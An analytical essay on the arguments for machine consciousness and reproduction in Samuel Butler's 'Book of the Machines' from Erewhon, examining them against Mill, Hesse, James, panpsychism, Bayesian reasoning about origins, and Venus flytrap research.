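# The arguments for machine consciousness and machine reproduction in Samuel Butler's "Book of the Machines"

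## The treatise and how its case is built

*Erewhon* is a satirical novel that the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) published anonymously in London in 1872. The title is an anagram of "nowhere". St John's College, Cambridge, in *Erewhon (1872)*, classes the book as utopian satire. A young sheep farmer in a British colony crosses a mountain range, finds an unknown country, and reports on its institutions, which are mostly inversions of those in Victorian England. The Erewhonians imprison the sick and treat swindlers with sympathy. They also have very little machinery, and the traveller's pocket watch horrifies them.

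Three chapters late in the book explain why the Erewhonians gave up their machines. An Erewhonian philosopher had written a treatise warning that machines might become conscious and that, at the rate they were developing, they would eventually rank above the human race. His countrymen believed him and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. The philosopher thinks about machines much as Charles Darwin thought about species in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), as things that descend from earlier forms and change along the way. In the Standard Ebooks edition, the treatise opens in *The Book of the Machines* and continues through *The Machines—Continued* and *The Machines—Concluded*.

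### Who is speaking

Butler presents the treatise through two fictional characters. The narrator, an English traveller, claims to have translated it from Erewhonian. Its author is a philosopher whom the narrator never names. Near the end, a second unnamed writer replies to the philosopher that machines are detached human limbs.

The philosopher also presents his opponents' views, sometimes for a page at a time, and readers can easily lose track of whose view he is giving. One well-known sentence is a prediction that the machines will rule people with a rod of iron but will not eat them. Henry Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, quotes it as part of the philosopher's own case. But the philosopher attributes this view to people who are content to become the machines' domestic animals, and he ends the passage by saying that he has nothing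 in common with such people.

The narrator leaves out a good deal. Early on he condenses several pages into a sentence. Then the philosopher suggests that thought may be the action of very small levers, and predicts that people will one day be able to examine a single hair under a microscope and know whether its owner can be insulted with impunity. The narrator says that the text became too obscure to translate at this point, and that he did not follow the argument. When he resumes, the philosopher has "changed his ground". The gap is awkward because the philosopher has just proposed that human sensation is mechanical, and he now needs a reason to think that an engine's mechanical action could amount to sensation. If he gave one, it was in the part the narrator left out.

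The narrator omits a second "hopelessly obscure" passage after a comparison between blood and city crowds. In the last chapter he drops an argument about whether the employers of an engine driver act spontaneously. That loss matters less, because the philosopher has already said that nothing in the world has a will of its own. The biggest omission is a classification of machines into genera, species and varieties with common ancestors, which the narrator says was far longer than everything he translated. He put off translating it, and then had to throw the original away to gain ten minutes during his escape.

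Atmore wonders whether Butler's publishers insisted on the cuts, but nothing in Butler's prefaces supports this. His letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, suggests a likelier motive. He told Darwin that readers do more of their own thinking when a piece like this leaves them puzzled. The missing pages are probably part of the joke, and in either case nobody can use them to repair the argument.

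### The text and what Butler said of it

Most people read the book in a version Butler revised in 1901. Trübner & Co. issued the first edition, Butler's *Erewhon, or, Over the range*, in 1872. It sold out in about three weeks, and Butler made small changes for a second edition that summer. In 1901 he revised the whole book for style and added about sixty pages. He explains in the 1901 preface to *Erewhon or, Over the Range* that he needed substantial new matter to renew the copyright. Later printings and websites mostly reproduce this revised text, including the 1923 Shrewsbury edition of Butler's *Erewhon or, Over the Range* and Project Gutenberg. Even Butler's *Erewhon (OCR results)*, an online file labelled 1872, has a header that lists a revised edition of 1910 as the source. The quotations from the treatise here come from Standard Ebooks' text, which uses the revised edition's chapter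 numbers.

It is harder to tell whether Butler changed the machine chapters for the 1901 edition. He does not list his additions, and he says he did his best to hide them from all but the best critics. There is some reason to expect only light revision, because in 1901 he was still fairly satisfied with the parts he had rewritten repeatedly, and he had already written this one three times: as the 1863 newspaper article "Darwin among the Machines", as a longer article in 1865, and as the chapters of 1872. The theory was certainly in the first edition, since he discussed it with Darwin in May 1872. But only a line-by-line comparison with Trübner's printing would show whether a particular phrase was added in 1901, so it would be unwise to base an argument on the date of a phrase.

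Butler disowned the argument almost as soon as it appeared. He told Darwin that the theory was "obviously absurd", that he had first developed it "for mere fun", and that he put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can defend an absurd proposition. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler defended Christian doctrine by arguing that it resembles the course of nature. Samuel Butler said he concealed this because the novel already contained as much heterodoxy as it could bear, and because explaining it would have spoiled the plausibility and the fun. He is more guarded in the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872. There he regrets that reviewers took the chapters for an attack on Darwin, calls them an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", and declines to name the book he had in mind.

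This does not settle whether any given step is valid. A step is valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, regardless of the author's state of mind. Even a hoaxer has to use some good steps to sound plausible. Butler never said which of his steps were distorted, and an absurd conclusion shows only that something earlier has gone wrong, not what. He also had a motive for playing the treatise down, because he was a little-known author writing to a famous scientist whom reviewers accused him of mocking. His confession does hint at where to look, since he names analogy as the trick. Atmore likewise takes the arguments seriously while leaving open how seriously Butler meant them, which seems the right approach.

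### The case in outline

The philosopher argues mostly in questions and returns to points as they occur to him. The summary below puts his points in order and turns his questions into statements.

1. Consciousness was once absent from the earth, and an observer ignorant of science would have called it impossible there.
2. It came all the same, so a new kind of mind may yet come, even if nobody can detect a sign of it now.
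3. Nobody can draw a sharp line around consciousness, or between machines and living things.
4. Plants pursue their own interest without brains, so either simple mechanisms have a trace of consciousness or conscious beings can descend from things with none.
5. Machines act regularly, but human conduct follows from causes too, so regular action does not show that a mind is absent.
6. Machines are improving far faster than animals or plants ever have.
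7. Many machines already consume their own fuel, and some regulate themselves and indicate what they need.
8. Machines already reproduce, with people doing for them what bees do for clover.
9. Competition forces people to keep improving machines, because whoever neglects them falls behind.
10. People already depend on machines so heavily that they could not survive the loss of them all.
11. Machines may therefore come to stand above people as people now stand above the beasts.
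12. It would be a dishonour to be superseded, however well the machines treated their inferiors.
13. A rebellion now will cause terrible suffering, but delay will make matters worse.
14. People should therefore destroy the more advanced machines, harmless as these are at present, and stop all further mechanical progress.

The outline makes the case look firmer than it is, because a question such as "is it not possible?" commits the philosopher to very little. Steps 1 to 5 reply to people who think a conscious machine is impossible, but all five could be true even if no machine ever became conscious. The material on speed, feeding, reproduction and competition in steps 6 to 10 moves the case from "may" towards "will", and most of it would be just as alarming if the machines felt nothing. The philosopher partly sees this when he says that people are giving machines a self-regulating power "which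 will be better than any intellect".

Step 12 differs from the others because it is a judgement of value, and the philosopher supports it only by describing his own horror. He says that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that a single ancestor of his, even a million years ago, had been another kind of being. Yet he also says that many millions of years of chance and change moulded the human body into its present shape, and one half of step 4 is the claim that the human race descended from things without consciousness. It is hard to see how he can reconcile his horror with this biology. If the biology is right, he is himself a product of the sort of change he dreads, and it does not seem to have harmed him.

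The philosopher cannot ask for the destruction of all machines, because by step 10 that would be fatal. He thinks that without tools or mechanical knowledge humanity would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few survivors worse off than monkeys. He therefore proposes destroying only the last three hundred years of improvements. He would have preferred five hundred, and he gives no argument for either figure. The Erewhonians settled on 271 after several years of wrangling over a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which they finally judged dangerous and which was just recent enough to fall within the limit. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country. The argument for any such limit concerns what machines can do and how fast they change, and a date is at best a rough guide to either.

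Atmore instead sorts the same material into eight arguments and one counter-argument, and notices that they do not all fit together. In one place the philosopher talks as if an engine that refuses to work had made a choice, but elsewhere he denies that even the driver chooses freely. Each argument might still answer a different objector, but nobody can accept them all and combine them into a single case.

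### Arguing from likeness

Much of the case rests on comparisons between machines and living things. Atmore defines an argument from analogy as one which says that if one thing resembles another in certain respects, it is likely to resemble it in others. His example is the clergyman William Paley, who argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that because animal bodies are complex in the way machines are, animals must also have had a designer. This form of argument is not faulty in itself, and doctors use it when they expect a drug that works in one mammal to work in another. But it can make a conclusion probable at best, and sometimes it gives the conclusion very little support.

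In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill explains how to judge an argument from analogy by weighing the known resemblances between two things against the known differences, while allowing for how much is unknown about both. A resemblance counts only if the property in question might depend on it. Mill uses the question of whether the moon is inhabited to show that one relevant difference can outweigh many resemblances. The moon is solid and roughly spherical like the earth, and the same sun lights both. But the moon seems to have no air or water, and if life on earth depends on those, life on the moon would have to arise from quite different causes. The resemblances would then give no reason to think the moon is inhabited.

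Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, states the same idea more precisely in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She divides the features of a comparison into the positive analogy (features the two things are known to share), the negative analogy (features in which they are known to differ) and the neutral analogy (features not yet known to belong to either group). Someone arguing from analogy tries to move a feature from the neutral group to the positive one. This is justified only if, within each thing, the shared features have some causal connection with the predicted feature. Even fifty shared properties give no support for predicting another if none of them has anything to do with it.

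The philosopher's favourite machine is the vapour-engine, his name for the steam engine. He says that it takes in food and burns it with air as the human body does, and that it has a pulse and a circulation. He asks what it might not attain to if given half the time that man has had. The positive analogy is real, and he admits some of the negative analogy too, granting that the human body is more versatile and that no vapour-engine ever made another by itself. The weak point is the causal connection between burning fuel and having a mind. A candle flame also consumes fuel with air, and so do plants, which the philosopher himself describes as having no apparent consciousness. So burning fuel, on its own, is poor evidence of a mind now or later. But if people do not know what consciousness depends on, they also cannot be sure that engines will always lack it.

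The philosopher says that the parallel is not complete and probably never will be. He asks only whether there is enough analogy to make people feel "seriously uneasy", which is a modest claim and probably a fair one. Mill thought that even a weak analogy was useful as a guide to further investigation. But the philosopher wants people to smash three centuries of inventions because of this one, and to justify that he would need an argument about the stakes as well as the likeness.

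Some of the treatise's comparisons are illustrations rather than arguments from analogy, and it would be unfair to test them as arguments. For example, the philosopher compares blood cells to people in city streets mostly to help the reader see a body as a crowd of living agents. A reader who found the comparison unhelpful could skip it without losing any of the argument.

The clover is a counterexample to the claim that a thing which needs outside help to reproduce has no reproductive system, because the clover has one and needs bees. It need not resemble an engine in any other way, so pointing out differences between bees and engineers doesn't save the claim. The example removes one reason for denying that machines reproduce, but it doesn't show that they do.

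The treatise compares the vapour-engine to the human body, noting that both take in food and have a pulse. This is an argument from analogy, so each further difference between the two weakens it, as Mill and Hesse describe.

Fourth, some comparisons stretch a definition. The philosopher compares two things until it seems arbitrary to apply a word to only one of them, and then applies it to both. A word that covers more cases usually gives less information about each, and an argument goes wrong when it continues as though the word still had its old meaning.

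### The egg-shell and the egg-cup

The best example of this comes early in the first chapter. The philosopher asks six questions in a row, beginning with who can say that the vapour-engine has not a kind of consciousness, and moving on to where consciousness begins and whether anyone can draw any line at all. He then turns to a hen's egg without answering any of them.

He argues that an eggshell is as much a machine as an egg-cup is. He assumes that the egg-cup is a machine, since it is a device for holding the shell. The shell is a device for holding the egg, so the two have the same function. He says they are even made of similar material, since the shell is delicate white ware, "pure pottery". The hen makes the shell inside her body, whereas egg-cups are made outside the body, but she also builds her nest outside herself, merely for convenience, and the nest is no more a machine than the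 shell is. He concludes that a "'machine' is only a 'device.'"

It is false that an egg-shell is pottery, since the shell is mostly calcium carbonate and pottery is fired clay. The error does not harm the argument, because the material is irrelevant, and a wooden egg-cup would hold an egg equally well. The nest is a better example. It works as an objection to the view that machines differ from natural things because their makers produce them outside their own bodies, since birds make nests that way too. But the distinction can be drawn in other ways. For instance, a potter has a plan for the cup, and nobody supposes that the hen has one for the shell.

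The philosopher uses the egg-shell comparison to make a new definition feel natural, in which a machine is anything that serves a function. Atmore classes the comparison as an argument by analogy, but such an argument uses a likeness to help guess something unknown about one of the two things. Everyone already knows what shells and cups do, and the philosopher predicts nothing new about either. He is also doing more than illustrating, because he draws a conclusion. The shell might be read as a counterexample to the claim that no part or product of a living body is a machine, but it is a machine only in the wide sense that he announces in his last sentence, so the argument depends on that definition.

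This definition is a fair way of saying that bodies are full of contrivances, and Paley would have agreed, though he would have gone on to infer a contriver. But it does not help with the question about the vapour-engine. If shells, nests and egg-cups are all machines, then most machines have no claim to consciousness, and calling something a machine tells us almost nothing about whether it has a mind. The philosopher has shown, at most, that some of what living things produce belongs with machines, and it does not follow that some machines belong with living things, as he wants to suggest. The second writer agrees that limbs and machines are the same sort of thing and bases his reply on that likeness, saying that a machine is merely a supplementary limb.

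## Consciousness arose once, so it could arise again

The philosopher begins his treatise with the earth as a lifeless, hot ball whose crust is slowly cooling. He imagines a human being who knows no physical science looking at this "seeming cinder" as though it were some other world.

The philosopher reasons from this picture in four steps:

1. At one time nothing on earth was conscious.
2. An observer at that time who knew no science would have seen no sign of consciousness to come, and would have declared it impossible.
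3. Conscious creatures later appeared.
4. So the lack of any visible sign of a new kind of consciousness does not show that none will appear.

Step 4 follows from the others. The history of the earth disproves the rule that whatever shows no sign of coming will never come. Anyone in 1872 who dismissed conscious machines only because no engine had yet shown any sign of consciousness was relying on that rule.

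But the argument supports nothing stronger. The same observer would have seen no sign that clouds would ever do arithmetic, and if he had called that impossible, he would not have been proved wrong so far. None of the four steps depends on any feature of machines, so they apply to rivers and clouds as much as to the vapour-engine. The philosopher seems to realise this. According to the narrator, he went on to ask whether the "primordial cell" of a new kind of life already existed on earth, and pointed to the higher machines. Any reason for picking out machines has to come from that later inquiry.

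The observer was ignorant of science, but knowing physics might not have helped him much. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes the physicist John Tyndall, who called the passage from the physics of the brain to the facts of consciousness "unthinkable". If Tyndall was right, a physicist watching the cinder might have predicted oceans, and perhaps even moving bodies, without predicting that one of those bodies would feel anything. The philosopher could therefore have made his observer an expert and had a better argument, though it would still have been only a warning against confidently denying that consciousness could arise again.

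### Atmore's objection from the uniformity of nature

Atmore calls this opening argument scientific heresy. He thinks it conflicts with the scientific assumption that natural processes work the same way at all times ("what we observe going on now goes on always"). He traces the mistake to Paley's theology. A watchmaker has to obey the laws of physics, but it would be odd to suppose that God had to obey them while designing them, so for Paley there was a time before the present laws applied. Atmore adds that Butler may have had in mind P. H. Gosse, a naturalist who argued that God created the world complete with traces of a past that never happened.

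The objection seems to confuse the laws of nature with the things that exist under them. The molten earth had no oceans and the later earth did, but the laws governing water did not change. In the same way, consciousness could be new without any new law. The philosopher's imagined observer is wrong because he doesn't know the laws.

The philosopher also explicitly commits himself to uniformity, writing in the last chapter of Standard Ebooks' text that "like futures will invariably follow like presents". He treats this as the basis of every plan people make, and thinks they fail to foresee the future only because they know too little about the past and present. He is therefore unlikely to have believed that consciousness arose by breaking the rules.

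Atmore might press the point harder by supposing that nobody could have deduced consciousness even from a complete knowledge of physics. Something new would then seem to have entered nature. But a constant law could still have linked certain arrangements of matter to consciousness, with no instances until those arrangements first existed. Uniformity helps the philosopher here, because it implies that whatever conditions once produced consciousness will produce it again wherever they recur. But he lacks a reason to think that they could recur in an engine.

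### A mind unlike any known one

The philosopher next argues that a new phase of mind may yet appear, as different from every known one as an animal's mind is from a plant's. Consciousness, he says, was itself once new, and it came later than individual centres of action and reproductive systems, both of which plants have. "There was a time when fire was the end of all things," he writes, and another when rocks and water were. He thinks it would be absurd to define the new phase, because nothing in human experience could help anyone conceive of it.

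Atmore explains that if machines need not have the human kind of consciousness, arguing that they could never have that kind doesn't defeat the case. This is a fair reply to the objection that an engine has no nerves. But it also makes the prediction very hard to assess. If nobody can conceive of the new state, nobody could recognise it or confirm that it was absent, and it is unclear why it should count as a mind at all. Fire, rocks and life are also a short series to predict from, and they suggest at most that something new will appear.

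In the last chapter the philosopher returns to this idea by imagining a very early plant that could reflect on the animals beginning to live alongside it. The plant would have thought itself exceedingly acute, he says, if it had guessed that animals would one day become "real vegetables". Unlike the man watching the cinder, who expects nothing new, the plant notices something new and expects it to improve, but assumes that improving means becoming more like a plant. The philosopher thinks that people are just as mistaken when they suppose that no life could develop beyond theirs, or deny that mechanical life is life because it is so different from their own.

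This is funny, and it is a reasonable warning against vanity. It is weak as evidence because the philosopher has put the plant next to animals, which everyone already knows are alive. He could have put it next to a crystal, which also takes up material from its surroundings and grows into a regular shape, and the plant would have been right to deny that the crystal was alive. The story doesn't help us decide whether machines are more like the animals or the crystal.

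### Either mind was always there or it began

The most ambitious argument of the first chapter comes after the philosopher has described a plant that eats flies and a potato that grows towards the light. He offers a choice between two views:

- Much of what people call mechanical and unconscious action contains more consciousness than they have allowed. In that case, many actions of the higher machines contain germs of consciousness.
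- The human race descended from things that had no consciousness at all. In that case there is "no *a priori* improbability" in conscious machines descending from the present ones.

He allows one exception to the second point, the apparent lack of a reproductive system in machines, and promises to deal with it later.

The two options cover nearly every case. Human ancestry runs back through the first cells to the minerals they came from, and either consciousness is absent at some point along that line or it is not. The philosopher leaves out the view that bodies evolved but God supplied the souls. His argument is well designed because it should work whichever of the two options is true. It fails only if the conclusion about machines does not follow from one of them, so each needs a separate test.

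### If mind was always there

The first view leads towards panpsychism, the idea that some form of mind is present throughout nature, even in simple matter. Serious people in Butler's time were drawn to it. The mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *Body and Mind with Other Essays*, divides knowledge into the sciences of lifeless matter, the sciences of living bodies, and the sciences that suppose other creatures to be conscious. He says that scientists have firmly bridged the gap between the first two. William Harvey, for example, showed that the movement of the blood follows the laws of hydrodynamics, like water in pipes. Clifford then asks whether anyone can build a similar bridge from physics to consciousness, and insists that nobody will do so without first realising how deep that gap is.

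His own theory was that every piece of matter has a corresponding element of "mind-stuff", and that these elements form a consciousness only when they are arranged in the right order, as they are in a brain.

James explains why a believer in evolution might want such a theory. According to evolution, the atoms that once drifted in a nebula have merely been rearranged into human brains. Yet feeling seems to be something entirely new. Calling the earliest consciousness "nascent" doesn't help, because a faint feeling is still a feeling. James compares this excuse to one in the novel *Mr Midshipman Easy*, where a girl pleads that her illegitimate baby was a very small one. He concludes that if evolution is to have no gaps, consciousness must have been there "at the very origin of things".

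Clifford, James and the philosopher all start from the continuity of bodies. The philosopher uses it to make the difference between people and machines look small. Clifford and James think it leaves the gap between body and mind as wide as before, and that anyone who wants continuity there as well has to put something mental into matter from the start. James presents this solution as what evolution seems to demand, but then rejects it, arguing that atoms of mind could never add up to a larger mind.

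In James's best-known example, twelve men stand in a row, and each thinks as hard as he can of one word from a twelve-word sentence. Nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. The sociologist and philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued that feelings do combine, because people hear separate taps up to about sixteen a second and a single musical tone beyond that. James replied that the effects of the taps might fuse in the nerves before anyone feels anything, just as rapid electric shocks to a frog's muscle produce one steady contraction instead of many twitches. He added that cuts through the nervous system break up consciousness, which they should not do if feelings could fuse by themselves, since the feelings on either side could still join across the cut.

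Philosophers now call this the combination problem, and it is a serious difficulty for the philosopher's first option. Even if every particle of iron had a trace of mind, the vapour-engine might still have no experiences of its own, just as the twelve men do not together form a thirteenth mind. On Clifford's theory, lifeless things have mind-stuff but no consciousness.

The philosopher also wants to find his germs of consciousness specifically in the higher machines. Panpsychism alone gives him no reason to look there, because a heap of scrap iron would contain as many traces of mind as a locomotive made from it. If those traces were the danger, smashing the engines would be useless, since the pieces would keep them. To single out the higher machines, he would need to know which arrangements of matter join small minds into a large one, and panpsychists still have no agreed answer.

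### If mind began

On the second view, consciousness emerged in creatures whose parts and distant ancestors had none. If so, unconscious things can give rise to conscious ones, and the philosopher is right that this removes an objection to conscious machines.

It doesn't follow that machines have the same prospects as animals. Birds descended from animals that could not fly, so fliers can descend from non-fliers, but this is no reason to expect flying snails. To judge whether snails' descendants could fly, one would need to know what made flight possible for the ancestors of birds, such as feathers and suitable forelimbs, and whether snails have anything that could serve the same purpose.

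The ancestors of humans were living things from the first cell onwards. They fed and repaired themselves, reproduced with variations, and later grew nerve cells. Any or all of these traits might have been essential to consciousness, or something else that nobody has noticed might have been. When the philosopher speaks of the "descent" of machines, he implies that animals and machines are going through a single process that is bound to have similar results, but he would need to show this.

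His language also grows stronger as he goes on. From the cinder argument he concludes only that a new form of consciousness is *possible*, meaning that nothing known rules it out. From the choice between the two views he concludes that conscious machines are *not improbable in advance*, meaning that nobody has a reason to rate the chance as low before looking at the details. By the last chapter he is warning of "the doom which he [man] is preparing for himself", which makes sense only if the rise of the machines is *probable*.

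Showing that machine consciousness is possible is very different from showing that it is probable. Suppose a stranger has a sealed box of marbles and nobody else knows their colours. The first marble drawn could be red, and nobody else has grounds for calling that improbable, but they have no grounds for betting heavily on red either. To argue that machine consciousness is probable, the philosopher relies on the speed of mechanical progress.

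### How much one origin can prove

The origin of consciousness on Earth, the one planet that people know well, is weak evidence that consciousness arises easily wherever conditions allow. A small example using Bayes's theorem shows why. Under the theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

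Suppose that consciousness arises either easily, on 90% of planets like the early earth, or hardly ever, on 0.1% of them, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. An outsider picks one such planet at random and finds conscious creatures there. The chance of this was 0.9 under the "easy" hypothesis and 0.001 under the "hard" one, so the odds are now 900 to 1 in favour of "easy", and the outsider should be about 99.9% confident in it.

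Now suppose a native of some planet asks whether consciousness ever arose there. Anyone who can ask is conscious, so the answer had to be yes on either hypothesis. The evidence leaves the odds unchanged, and the native should stay at the starting probability, whether that was 50% or 1%. The philosopher's imaginary observer looks at the cinder as an outsider, but the philosopher and all his readers are natives.

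Some philosophers reject this calculation. They hold that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers, so the native would reach much the same odds as the outsider. This rule is controversial, partly because it would let people become almost certain that the universe is full of observers without looking at any of it.

Astronomers have studied the same problem for the origin of life. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, asked whether life's early start on Earth shows that life begins easily. They pointed out a selection effect. If evolution needs about 3.5 billion years to get from the simplest life to creatures who wonder about its origin, those creatures will always find that life on their planet started early, even if life is rare.

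An early start can still count for something. Let λ be the rate at which life arises on a suitable planet, Δt₁ the time within which it did arise on earth, and Δt₂ the longest it could have taken and still left time for human beings to evolve. Given that people are here to ask, the probability of so early a start is

(1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂)).

If λ is very large, this probability is close to 1. If λ is very small, life almost certainly arose only once and was equally likely to do so at any moment in the available time, so the probability is about Δt₁/Δt₂. The evidence favours a very high rate over a very low one by a factor of about Δt₂/Δt₁. On Spiegel and Turner's optimistic figures, that is 3 billion years divided by 200 million, or 15. On their conservative figures, it is 900 million divided by 800 million, or about 1.1. By a common convention, a factor below 10 is not a strong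 reason to prefer either hypothesis. Spiegel and Turner found that the final answer depended mainly on prior assumptions about λ.

The evidence about life's origin has improved since then. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, and found odds of at least about 13 to 1 in favour of life starting rapidly. He warns that the date may be wrong and that planets like the earth may be rare.

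None of this shows that consciousness arises easily, and its late appearance suggests that it may not. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, in *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016), date it to a little over 500 million years ago, roughly three billion years after life began. Kipping (2020) considered the related question of intelligence in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, and concluded that life would probably emerge again if the earth's history were re-run, but that intelligence "may not be as inevitable".

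A second origin of consciousness would be much better evidence that it could arise again. Spiegel and Turner make this point about life, since people had to find themselves on a planet where life arose at least once, but not on one where it arose twice. Octopuses may already be such a case for consciousness. Their last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal. If octopuses are conscious and that animal was not, consciousness has arisen at least twice on earth. That would be a good reason to think it arises fairly easily in animals with complex nervous systems. But both origins would have involved nerve cells, so they would be little evidence about whether a steam engine could become conscious.

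### Function or living matter

The philosopher needs a premise about what consciousness depends on, and researchers still disagree about this. Computational functionalism, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines it, is the view that computational organisation determines whether something is conscious. On this view, being made of iron would not in itself prevent an engine from being conscious. Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on being alive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a version by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who holds that consciousness serves to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. The vapour-engine burns coal but has no such body, since it remains an engine when it goes cold, whereas a starved animal dies and decays. Even this view might not exclude every machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy*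 (2026) notes that some other material might in principle have the same causal powers as living tissue. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish two forms of biological naturalism. On the first, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack consciousness because it was not biological. They argue that no experiment could support this, since a patient with a chip in place of part of the brain would go on reporting the same experiences. On the second, living matter is necessary because it can process information in ways that machines cannot. Scientists can test this, but they would have to show both that some ability is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig think there is little evidence for this so far. They don't conclude that functionalism is right, because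 consciousness might depend on something that is neither computational nor confined to living things.

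## Behaviour as evidence of consciousness

People do not need a theory of consciousness to suspect that a dog has it. They go by what the dog does. The philosopher turns to the same kind of evidence after the egg-shell, and looks for early signs of consciousness in a plant that eats flies, a potato, an oyster and a pair of railway engines. He draws three conclusions from them:

- If acting for a purpose is the mark of consciousness, then plants are conscious.
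- Nobody can draw a line between conscious and unconscious things, so nobody can put machines on the far side of it.
- If sensation is itself chemical and mechanical, then being mechanical does not disqualify a machine.

The statements about purpose and mechanism are hard to fault, though they prove less than he wants. The statement about the line is mistaken.

### The plant that eats flies

The philosopher describes "a kind of plant that eats organic food with its flowers". When a fly settles on a flower, the petals close and hold it until the plant has absorbed it, but they do not close on a drop of rain or a piece of stick. He is surprised that a plant with no apparent awareness looks after its own interest so well, and he asks what consciousness is for if the plant can do this without it.

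In 1874 T. H. Huxley, Darwin's ally, suggested that an animal's consciousness affects its body no more than the steam-whistle affects the working of a locomotive. If so, consciousness has no use, and nobody would ever need it to explain behaviour. Most people would say instead that consciousness helps with tasks that a fixed reaction handles badly. Snapping shut on a fly may not be one of those tasks, so the plant's success without consciousness would not show that consciousness is useless to a fox.

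The philosopher then considers the objection that a plant has no reason because it cannot help growing, just as a wound-up clock cannot help going. He replies that a healthy boy with enough to eat cannot help growing either. This is a sound counterexample to the rule that whatever grows involuntarily has no mind. But nobody credits the boy with a mind because he grows, so the plant's growth is not evidence that it has one.

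### What the Venus flytrap responds to

The philosopher does not name his plant, but the closest fit is the Venus flytrap, whose traps are hinged leaves, not flowers. Each leaf has two lobes edged with spikes, usually with three stiff hairs on the inner face of each lobe. Charles Darwin reported experiments on the plant in *Insectivorous Plants* (1875), three years after *Erewhon* appeared. The lobes stayed open when he let drops of water, and then a thin broken stream, fall on the hairs from a height, although he later found the same hairs to be highly sensitive. A fine human hair dangled so that it brushed against the plant's hairs had no effect, but a thicker cotton thread of the same length closed the trap.

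The philosopher was right that the plant ignores rain but wrong that it ignores a stick, because a Venus flytrap will close on almost anything solid that bends its hairs. Its leaves respond differently to food only after they have closed. Darwin found that they reopened in about a day if they had caught nothing digestible, but stayed shut for many days on an insect.

Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues (2016), in *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials*, worked out much of how the trap responds to prey. Bending one of the trap's hairs sets off an action potential, a brief electrical pulse that spreads through the trap and resembles the pulse in a nerve. One pulse has no visible effect, but two within about 30 seconds close the trap. The researchers taped an electrode to the outside of traps and let them catch crickets 6 to 12 millimetres long. In five recordings,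 the struggling cricket set off an average of 63 pulses in the first hour.

The researchers then imitated a struggling cricket by bending the hairs by hand, once a minute after the trap had closed, up to 60 times. Four hours after the first pulse, they measured the activity of selected genes. Two pulses were enough to switch on the pathway of jasmonic acid, a hormone that many plants produce when touched or wounded. The genes for digestive enzymes needed about five, as did the gene for a channel that takes up sodium from the prey. Further pulses raised the channel gene's activity as much as 60-fold. The trap therefore produces more digestive juice for a bigger or livelier insect.

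Two further tests showed that this response depends on the hormone rather than on the insect itself. When the researchers sprayed open traps with the active form of the hormone, the traps slowly closed and secreted digestive fluid, although nothing had touched them. When they blocked the hormone first, even 60 pulses did not switch on the genes, and the traps reopened as if empty.

 

The University of Würzburg's *Plants can do maths* (2016) reported these results and said that the flytrap "carefully plans its meals". That phrase suits the philosopher's argument, but later work makes the planning look much simpler. The University of Würzburg's *How the Venus Flytrap Counts* (2020) describes how Japanese and German researchers bred flytraps containing a protein that lights up when the calcium in a cell rises. Each touch sent a wave of calcium across the trap. The calcium peaked within seconds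 and had mostly gone after a minute. If a second touch came soon enough, its calcium added to what remained from the first, and the total crossed the threshold for closing. If it came too late, the total stayed below the threshold until a third touch followed soon after. A leaking bucket "counts to two" in the same way if it overflows only when someone pours in two jugs quickly. In 2020 the researchers did not yet know how the count continues to five.

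The rule of two touches also has exceptions. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* reports that one touch can be enough. In *Thermal petiole wounding triggers trap closure in Dionaea muscipula*, Bergstrom and Helfrich (2026) tested 15 plants and found that a hot soldering iron on the leaf stalk can close the trap with no prey near it.

The experiments show that calcium and a hormone explain the trap's behaviour without any awareness of flies. They do not show that a plant so easily fooled has no mind, since surgeons can make a conscious patient see flashes by stimulating the brain with a current.

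### Two ways to read the potato

The philosopher uses a potato to argue that behaviour can be evidence of consciousness. He says that a potato in a dark cellar has "a certain low cunning". It sends its shoots along the floor, up the wall and out at the window, and uses any earth it meets on the way. He imagines it saying that it will overshadow one neighbour and undermine another, and claims that it says these things by doing them, which is "the best of languages". He then asks, "What is consciousness if this is not consciousness?"

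Botanists now attribute the bending to auxin, a growth hormone that collects on the shaded side of a shoot. The cells there grow longer than those on the lit side, so the shoot bends towards the window.

Atmore thinks the potato example is plainly a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that discredits an assumption by drawing a ridiculous conclusion from it. The assumption is that behaviour that serves a purpose must come from conscious intention. Theologians made a similar assumption when they inferred a designer from the usefulness of eyes and wings. On this reading, Butler expects readers to laugh at the potato and give up the assumption.

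The other reading takes the potato passage literally, and Butler's later books give it some support. *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) traces how Butler came to hold that instinct and heredity are forms of memory. In *Life and Habit* (1878) he called each cell of the body a person with an intelligent soul, though perhaps of a low class. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he asked readers to see "every atom in the universe as living and able to feel and remember". He insisted he was in earnest, and in 1887 he described all his other biological writing as a development of the chapters on machines.

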